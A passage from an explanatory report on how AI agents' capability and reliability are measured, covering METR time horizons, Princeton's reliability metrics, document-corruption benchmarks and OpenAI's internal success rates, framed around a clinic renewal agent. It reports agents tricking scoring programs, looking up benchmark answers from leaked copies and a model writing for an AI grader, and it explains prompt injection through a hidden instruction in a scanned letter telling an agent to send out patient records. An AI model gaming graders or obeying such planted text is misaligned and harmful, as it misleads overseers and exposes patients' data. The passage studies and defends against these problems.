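The philosophy test is the more informative of the two because it compares models with people directly. Many competent programmers would also fail to design an evaluation that specialists at METR would want to use, and a verdict of "not useful" can cover anything from nonsense to a nearly useful design. Even so, the contrast with the week-long programming tasks suggests that an agent able to do a week of well-specified engineering may still be poor at deciding what is worth building.

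Training methods are a likely explanation. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers immediately, as it can in programming and mathematics. A computer can't automatically check whether a research direction was good, and it may take years to find out. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, supports this explanation. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration in a test that gave models no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, though it had too little early data to be sure. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell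 short on open-ended work.

The clinic's agent would also need judgment, at least to decide whether a patient's vague message about feeling "a bit off" should delay a renewal. This is simpler work than inventing an evaluation or grading philosophy, and agents might do it far better. But developers can't train agents for it as easily as they train them for coding, because they have no program to mark the answers.

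### Cheap tasks and costly ones

Agents also fall behind people on problems that reward a large budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a second measure METR has tried, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researcher on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. The record had already fallen from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, so few easy gains remained. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

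Six models then worked on the same problem, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and a single contest can't represent research in general. Still, the result adds information about open-ended work, where people have to choose which ideas to drop. The contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. A time horizon leaves out this kind of work because METR's ordinary tasks have a clear goal that somebody already knows how to reach.

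### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

To estimate how long a task an agent can complete, METR needs some tasks that the agent completes and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few to show the limit of its ability. METR's estimate for the model is 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours that extends much further above the estimate than below it. According to Lee, David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is extremely noisy.

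At the top of the scale, one or two task results can change the estimate greatly. In a simplified calculation, an agent with a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's attempts ten tasks that take people 16 hours each. If it completes five, its estimated 50% horizon is 16 hours. With six successes the estimate is 32 hours, and with seven it is 68. In practice, results on shorter tasks would make the estimate more stable, but luck can still affect it substantially when a suite has only a few dozen long tasks.

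For the same reason, cheating affects the measured horizons of the best models most. Suppose the agent seems to complete seven of the ten tasks, but reviewers decide that it tricked the scoring program in two of them. If they count those two runs as failures, its horizon drops from 68 hours to 16, which may be unfair if the agent could have done the work honestly. If they leave the two runs out, the agent has five successes in eight and a horizon of about 38 hours. A person has to pick one of these rules, and the choice can change the result more than several months of real progress would.

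Including more long tasks can reduce the uncertainty in estimates of how long a task an agent can complete. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times across the whole suite are expert estimates because valid measurements were missing.

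The cost of timing people on long tasks helps explain the gaps. If four people each spent 40 hours on each of 30 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 4,800 hours of skilled work, or $720,000 at $150 an hour, before testing any agents. Some of those people would also fail, leaving fewer completion times to average.

If experts estimate double the true time for every task, every horizon is also doubled, but the doubling time is still correct. If they overestimate long tasks more than short ones, the horizon appears to grow faster than it does. This second error would be hard to detect because the estimated times are concentrated among the long tasks that determine the latest results.

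The software that runs the test also affects the results somewhat. When METR moved the same tasks from its own testing system to one developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Most of these changes were probably due to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in the old system, and METR concluded that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

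METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its January 2026 task suite. The longer tasks added in November should raise that limit but will not remove it, because agents improve faster than anyone can measure how long people take on tasks that last for weeks.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

On the chart, each doubling of task length counts as the same amount of progress, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. In their reanalysis of METR's results, Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption with item-response theory, a method exam designers use to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the same set of answers. They applied it with the tasks as questions and the AI systems as students.

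They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. To check whether the flexibility helped, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the data, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. Their curve predicted these results better than METR's line.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly harder. An agent therefore needs much less new ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the chart shows both as a tenfold rise. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so some of the growth between them came from crossing the flat range.

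This affects the older part of the trend most. For tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in step with the logarithm of human time, so the more recent doublings appear to reflect steady gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result makes it risky to fit one line through all the models and extend it, because doing so assumes that a doubling in 2023 reflected the same gain in ability as a doubling in 2026.

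The reanalysis also bears on whether agents are becoming more consistent. METR fits a separate steepness for each agent, so the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons can vary. The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly eleven times for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder noted that the newer model's 80% horizon was no better than that of older models, as if it could complete longer tasks but was no more dependable on short ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with a single steepness for all agents predicted better than METR's on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared steepness, the ratio is the same for every agent, and the apparent stagnation at 80% would be mostly noise. Simpler models often predict well when data are scarce, so this result does not prove that every agent has the same steepness, but it is a reason not to read much into one low result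 at 80%.

### What a long horizon leaves out

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour result. He argued that a test with a 50% pass mark does not address reliability at all. He also pointed out that many engineers oversee projects lasting months, which no two-day task resembles. On reliability, METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher success rates.

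If METR is right, the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon at a fixed delay. If the 50% horizon is four times as long as the 80% horizon, the delay is two doublings, or about seven months at the latest pace. If it is eleven times as long, the delay is about a year. So if an agent can complete half of its week-long tasks today, a successor would complete four-fifths of them within about a year. Even if the 99% horizon follows the same trend, we can't estimate when it will reach a week, because nobody knows its ratio to the 50% horizon.

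Other objections concern the tasks. *Against the METR graph*, by the writer Nathan Witkin, argues that they are too unrealistic to support conclusions about jobs, and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program can score every task, which rules out most value judgments. None of the tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

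That last difference matters most where mistakes can do serious harm. Suppose an agent repairing a program tries a bad fix, sees a test fail, undoes the change and succeeds on the third attempt. METR scores this run the same as one without a mistake, which is right for most programming. But an agent that sends two wrong prescriptions before the correct one has not completed its task in any useful sense. A horizon therefore measures whether an agent eventually succeeds, but not how much damage it might do on the way.

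METR largely agrees about the limits of its tasks. It describes the tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Evidence from inside companies also suggests shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for the company's agents in October on research tasks of two to four hours. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such records and the forecasts is widening.

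METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of ten minutes or several weeks in another field. Without timed medical tasks, nobody can tell where a clinic's work falls in that range. If the growth rate is similar everywhere, a field with a horizon a hundred times shorter than software's would reach software's current level in less than seven doublings, or about two years at the pace of the November update.

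But the clinic may not need an agent with a longer horizon. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, a thousand prescription renewals that each take a nurse five minutes are a five-minute task, although together they fill two working weeks. A week-long horizon shows that an agent can often finish a complicated project, whereas the clinic needs an agent that gets the same five-minute task right for patient after patient.

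## Tests of whether agents behave consistently

An agent can handle a request correctly once and get the identical request wrong later. Most benchmarks would miss this because they run each task once and report the average success rate. In 2024, New York City's official chatbot gave different answers, all wrong, to ten journalists who asked the same question, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

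Researchers can detect this kind of inconsistency by running each task several times. They may report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass<sup>*k*</sup>, the chance that all of them do. Pass@*k* is useful to a programmer who can test several versions and keep the best one, but pass<sup>*k*</sup> matters more in a clinic, where every attempt affects a patient.

The pass<sup>*k*</sup> measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates a customer-service desk. GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass<sup>8</sup> was 25%, according to Khanal and colleagues. If GPT-4o had been 61% likely to complete each task, its pass<sup>8</sup> would have been about 2%. It must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others much less often.

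### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a clinic's renewal requests. Agent A always fails on the same 30%, the requests involving a drug from another clinic. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every request.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 70% | 99.8% |
| Success on all five attempts | 70% | 17% |
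| Errors in 1,000 requests after a nurse takes 300 | 0 | 210 |

The clinic can deploy Agent A if a fixed rule sends every request that involves another clinic's drug to a nurse, because the agent gets the other 700 right. No such rule would work for Agent B, since it would still get about 210 of the remaining 700 requests wrong whichever 300 the nurse took.

The filter works only if a rule can detect something that Agent A's failures have in common. Repeated tests might show that an agent always fails tasks 4, 9 and 17, but they don't show whether it will fail with the clinic's next patient. To predict that, someone has to work out why the agent failed those tasks, and the reason might be as hard to detect as an unrecorded pregnancy.

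Agent B's one advantage is that voting improves its results. If the clinic ran it five times on each request and followed the majority, 84% of the results would be right, and 25 runs would raise that to 98%. Voting would not help Agent A. Real agents seem to be more like Agent A, since repeated attempts at a task in METR's data usually all succeeded or all failed. A good filter is therefore likely to help most agents more than voting would.

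### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess how often a system fails separately from how much harm a failure does. They divided reliability into four parts and measured these with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task turn out the same way.
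- Robustness is whether the agent copes with technical faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

The February 2026 version covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

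The Princeton team tested agents on 165 questions from GAIA, which an agent answers by browsing the web and working with files, and on the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, injected tool faults with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An older model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules.

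The table defines one metric from each part and gives the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, in which the model completed 60.3% of the tasks.

| Part | Metric | Definition | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency | Average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed | 0.795 |
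| Robustness | Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ accuracy with the originals, at most 1 | 0.872 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of all success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.567 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules | 0.949 |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that an agent always completes or always fails, and 0 for one it completes half the time. Agent A would score 1 and Agent B would score 0.16. GPT-5.2 is much closer to Agent A. With five runs per task, its score implies mixed results on between a fifth and a third of the tasks and identical results on the rest.

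The February version had a mistake in this formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, are therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. They still show that, depending on the model, between 25% and 70% of the tasks sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed under identical conditions.

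This happened even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero wherever the developer allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the developer's servers. Companies often use a higher randomness setting because it can improve accuracy, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones tested.

Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions on each run but varied the order. The order can matter even when every run succeeds. If the clinic's agent sometimes sends the renewal before it checks the kidney tests, a lost connection between the two steps leaves an unchecked order at the pharmacy. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

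Most agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that timed out, but had more trouble with reworded instructions. GPT-5.2's robustness score means that its accuracy on the airline tasks fell from about 60% to 53% when the requests were reworded. This kind of drop would matter in a clinic, which can standardize its software but can't control how patients word their messages. Several models lost more accuracy on GAIA than on the airline tasks, perhaps because a slight misreading can lead to an entirely different web search, whereas a booking system allows only a few actions.

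GPT-5.2 broke a rule on about 5% of the airline tasks. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. These results depend on GPT-4o's assessment of the transcripts.

### Confidence as a warning sign

A clinic could use its agent's reported confidence to choose which requests to send to a nurse. This works only if the agent reports lower confidence on the requests it gets wrong, and discrimination measures how well it does so. Calibration, another of the study's metrics, measures how closely average confidence matches average success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated, but the clinic couldn't use its confidence to choose which requests to check.

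Calibration has clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. GPT-5.2 scored 0.567, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A score like that helps little in a simple model where confidence scores follow bell curves. Suppose an agent gets 40% of requests wrong and passes the 30% on which it is least confident to a nurse. With discrimination of 0.567, it still gets 37% of the remaining requests wrong. With 0.75, the highest overall score in the Princeton results, it gets 29% wrong. Even with perfect discrimination, it would get 14% wrong, because the nurse would take only 30 of the 40 errors in every 100 requests, leaving 10 among the other 70.

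The study measured confidence by asking the agent, which is the only method open to most companies that use commercial models. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, and a separate model could review each run. Either might give a better warning than the agent's own reports. Still, the scores show that telling an agent to escalate whenever it is unsure is a weak safeguard.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

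The study's main conclusion is that accuracy has risen steadily while reliability has improved only slightly. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the results from both benchmarks, the least accurate agent completes 17% of tasks and has an overall reliability score of 0.69, an average of its scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. The most reliable agent completes more than four times as many tasks (75%), but its reliability score is only about a quarter higher (0.87).

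This comparison exaggerates the lag. An agent that completes almost nothing can still earn a high reliability score by failing the same tasks every time, so reliability scores have less room to improve. The better agent has closed 70% of the other agent's gap to a perfect score in accuracy and 58% in reliability, which is a much smaller difference than the comparison above suggests.

Of the parts of the score, predictability rises most between these two agents, from 0.43 to 0.84. Consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. Some of the rise in predictability may come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always reported 80% confidence would score 0.37 for calibration if it completed 17% of tasks and 0.95 if it completed 75%. The two agents' actual calibration scores are 0.36 and 0.93, so their confidence may hardly have changed while their accuracy rose to match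 it.

The evidence for a lag behind accuracy is strongest for consistency. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 35% accuracy and one with 72% accuracy have the same outcome consistency, 0.70. The more accurate agent is still more useful because more of its repeatable results are successes, but the outcome of its next run is no easier to predict from a single run.

METR's finding that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at similar rates does not contradict this, because time horizons do not measure whether an agent fails the same tasks every time.

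### Whether better models will close the gap

One objection is that agents will become consistent once they are accurate enough. This has a mathematical basis, because an agent that almost never fails has little opportunity to be inconsistent. Whatever the pattern of failures, an agent with an average accuracy of 80% has an outcome consistency of at least 0.36. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

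Rabanser and colleagues accept the point for near-perfect agents but doubt that it will soon apply to high-stakes work. They estimate that agents doing such work would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before unpredictable failures stopped mattering, and they do not think agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. The clinic's limit of one dangerous error in 10,000 falls within that range. The best accuracy on the Princeton tracker is 80%.

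They also concede that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly. If the trend in their February data continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Suppose an agent's reliability score rose from 0.80 to 0.85 in the past year, which closed a quarter of the gap to 1. If the score keeps gaining 0.05 a year, it will reach 1 in three years. If it instead keeps closing a quarter of the remaining gap each year, it will take more than 17 years to reach 0.999. Two years of data on a few models are not enough to tell which pattern is right.

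The data are also limited. The researchers used only 26 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. With five runs per task, each agent had 130 runs. Even if an agent passed all of them and the runs were independent, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate was probably below 2.3%. Keeping the faulty tasks would have distorted the results, because an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

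The Princeton team discovered that agents could read some of GAIA's answers from a file, and that many had looked up answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team closed these loopholes for the final version. It also added a missing piece of software, without which agents had failed every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. A fault like that can improve an agent's result in a consistency test, because failing every time counts as perfectly consistent.

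The models tested are also no longer the best available. In late November 2026 the tracker still had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest evidence comes from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, which the team added to its original set. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, with small reliability gains on the airline tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy has therefore held up in one test on newer models. The models of autumn 2026 might still be an exception, especially if developers have begun to train for consistency, as they may already have done for calibration and safety.

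### Long tasks and damaged documents

Most repeated-run tests use short tasks, and an agent's results on these can poorly predict its results on longer ones. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models three attempts each at every task. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. Four models succeeded on 93% to 95% of attempts at the short tasks. Of these, GLM-4.5 Air fell to 67% on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 fell to 83%.

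The study also tested a notepad that the scaffold showed to the model at every step. The notepad did not improve long-task performance for any of the ten models, even though it should help agents that lose track of earlier information. In an earlier trial, the extra steps and text it required seemed to hurt strong models more than the notepad helped them. A better design than this simple one might work, but these results are a reason not to assume that memory makes an agent more dependable.

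Two of the study's other findings are weaker. It reports that strong models' results vary about two and a half times as much on long tasks as on short ones, and treats this as a sign of capability. But the ratio follows almost entirely from the average success rates, because a pass-or-fail result varies most when success is near 50%. GLM-4.5 Air's success rate fell from 91% on short tasks to 73% on long ones, and any model with that drop would show a ratio of about 2.4. The study also reports "meltdowns" in up to 19% of the strongest models' runs, but it detects them by a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses, so it would miss an agent stuck repeating one tool call.

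Errors can also build up when an agent edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft benchmark that simulates long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. The three best of the 19 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions.

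This 25% is the average share of a document's content that was damaged by the end. It is sometimes misread as a failure rate, but it can't be used to work out how many documents came through intact. The errors were few but severe. If the loss had been even, each interaction would have damaged only about 1.4% of the content that was still correct. The models gave no sign of the errors, and a person who checked a few lines after each edit could easily miss them.

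The result seems to conflict with Khanal and colleagues' study, where scores on document tasks hardly fell as the tasks got longer. Those tasks started from fresh files, and some that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls. In DELEGATE-52, the damage accumulates over a long series of edits. A clinic's medication list is closer to DELEGATE-52, because staff and software update it after every visit and each update starts from the last version. If an agent deletes an allergy from the list, every later renewal relies on a list without it.

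Some of the 52 fields use unusual formats, such as textile patterns and 3D objects, so models may do better on ordinary medical records. A clinic can also avoid much of the danger by allowing the agent to submit only single changes, such as a new dose for one drug, instead of rewriting the whole list. Ordinary software can then apply each change and leave every other line alone.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

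All of these tests assume that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks, and their perturbations cover only ordinary variation and accidental faults. An agent that reads messages from strangers also has to withstand hostile messages.

The danger arises because the scaffold puts the clinic's rules, the patient's message and the text of a scanned letter into the model's prompt as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the clinic's rules priority, but a model can't always tell an instruction it should follow from text it should only read. Someone could therefore hide an instruction in a letter, for example to send the patient's records to another address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to break into the clinic's computers, because the agent already has permission to open the records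 and send messages.

An ordinary failure rate is a poor measure of this risk because an attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. If a hidden instruction works once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who sends 3,000 messages has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A published attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed and the skill of the attackers. The rate also goes out of date when someone invents a new attack method.

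Consistency can help an attacker. If an agent responds to the same text the same way every time, a message that fools it at one clinic will probably fool it at every other clinic that uses the same model and settings. The attacker can also buy access to the model and test messages in private.

No test can cover every message an attacker might write, so limiting what a deceived agent can do is more dependable protection. The clinic could let its agent send renewals only to the pharmacy already on the patient's record, and give it no tool for sending records anywhere else. A hidden instruction could still make the agent renew the wrong drug, so a doctor or a fixed rule would have to check for that. The limits would also be less convenient, because a person would have to change the pharmacy for a patient who has moved.

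## Records of agents doing real work

In the tests described so far, researchers prepared the tasks and usually knew what a correct result would look like. At work, people ask agents for whatever they need, and some requests are vague or impossible. Company records show how agents handle these requests. OpenAI has published the most detailed records, in two reports on how its researchers use coding agents.

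### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code, find faults in experiments and monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. OpenAI explained in September that an AI classifier reviews the sessions afterwards to judge whether the agent succeeded, and that the company groups tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. The November report uses an updated method and counts only tasks that agents finished without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

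| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Leaving out the tasks where people helped makes a large difference. In the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also varied by kind of work, which is why OpenAI calls the benefits "jagged". The rates below cover roughly August to October. Three come from OpenAI's summary, and the others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

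| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents did best at reading and reporting, and worst when they had to build or start something. The same pattern might appear in a clinic, where an agent might summarize a patient's record more reliably than it acts on it. The percentages would not apply there because the work is so different.

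Researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI itself cautions that changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the rise since March. Suppose agents did only two jobs, monitoring training runs and writing the code in the table's last row. If monitoring grew from a quarter of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 38.5% to 52% even if the agents got no better at either job. Something like this may have happened, since agents' output between January and August grew notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level work, which would pull the average down.

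The classifier is another source of doubt. In the September report, OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If 20 tasks in 100 were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 80, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier may also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar notes that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. This problem could grow with newer models. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That model came out too late to affect the October figures much, but it could affect the next ones. Outsiders can't check the classifier's judgments because OpenAI keeps the sessions private.

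### Whether benchmarks flatter agents

Even with these doubts, the records look much less impressive than METR's chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that the popular charts badly overstate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is growing. He uses OpenAI's reports and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam estimates that agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He compares these horizons with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. The estimates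 he gets this way are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the horizons he estimates for real work.

Those long horizons are extrapolations, not measurements. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, but the two models come from different companies and months. Agents have also improved since METR tested Mythos.

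Part of the gap may also come from METR's practice of timing people who are new to a project. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes could therefore count as a task of up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. If OpenAI's estimates assume the speed of an experienced insider, this could shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. OpenAI specifies only "a human" in describing its method, so the size of the correction is unknown.

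Gaps this large also occur between different kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by viewing the screen than for software and research tasks, partly because models process images poorly. In some work, task length barely predicts success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though a higher price should usually mean more hours of work.

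Naam is right that an agent's benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a task a company can give it. His multiples of 33 and 41 are much less certain, because the estimates he compares measure time differently and cover different kinds of work.

### Whether progress at work is slow

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would trail the benchmarks by a fixed delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more, because the delay would then keep getting longer. He bases it on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth.

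The success rates for OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check. Suppose success follows a logistic curve like METR's, and the bands represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. The March and October rates then imply these horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
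| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, according to TechRadar. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, their 80% horizon should have grown 3.8-fold in these seven months, but it grew much less. The 50% horizon also fell short of that pace, though it still grew quickly, doubling about every five months. The records support Naam's claim at both success rates, but the shortfall is far larger at 80%.

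The 80% figures in the table are sensitive to small errors because they lie far below the two time bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be 9.5 minutes. A few disputed classifications could shift the rate that much. Naam's own estimate should be more stable because OpenAI's charts include other time bands.

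Impossible requests also lower the 80% horizon. If 15% of researchers' requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam's correction is meant to remove this effect, but it depends on his estimate of how many requests were impossible. METR's benchmark has the opposite bias, because its designers mostly create tasks they think models might manage within a year or two. Progress on such tasks is likely to look faster than progress on work that wasn't selected this way.

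For high-stakes work, though, an 80% success rate is far too low, so it matters how long the remaining failures will take to disappear. A success rate can't double once it passes 50%, so the odds of success are a better measure of progress. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate of unaided success doubled to 46% in seven months, which means the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept nearly tripling every seven months, agents would reach 80% in about ten months, 99% in a little over two and a half years and 99.99% in more than five years. This is more an illustration than a forecast, since the mix of tasks will change and some requests will always be impossible. But it shows that even with fast progress, agents could take years to meet the clinic's standard of one dangerous error in 10,000.

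Other writers disagree about what such data show. *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, cites one of Naam's charts as a sign that graphs of exponential progress can mislead. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relies on METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Mowshowitz wrote before Naam's post and was not answering it. The two views may be compatible, because METR measured Anthropic's progress with benchmarks. Models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while their success with everyday requests improves more slowly.

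Records from Anthropic comparable to OpenAI's would help settle this. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less detail and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay from September, he also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

### Why people use agents that often fail

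An agent that fails more than half the time can still save its user a lot of work if its results are quick to check. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the average task takes 117 minutes instead of 180. Without the check, the researcher would save more time but would build on wrong results in 54% of cases.

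OpenAI's researchers value its agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). That choice was hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Their actual use of agents is better evidence. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September, although OpenAI notes that a shift to more expensive models can also raise this figure.

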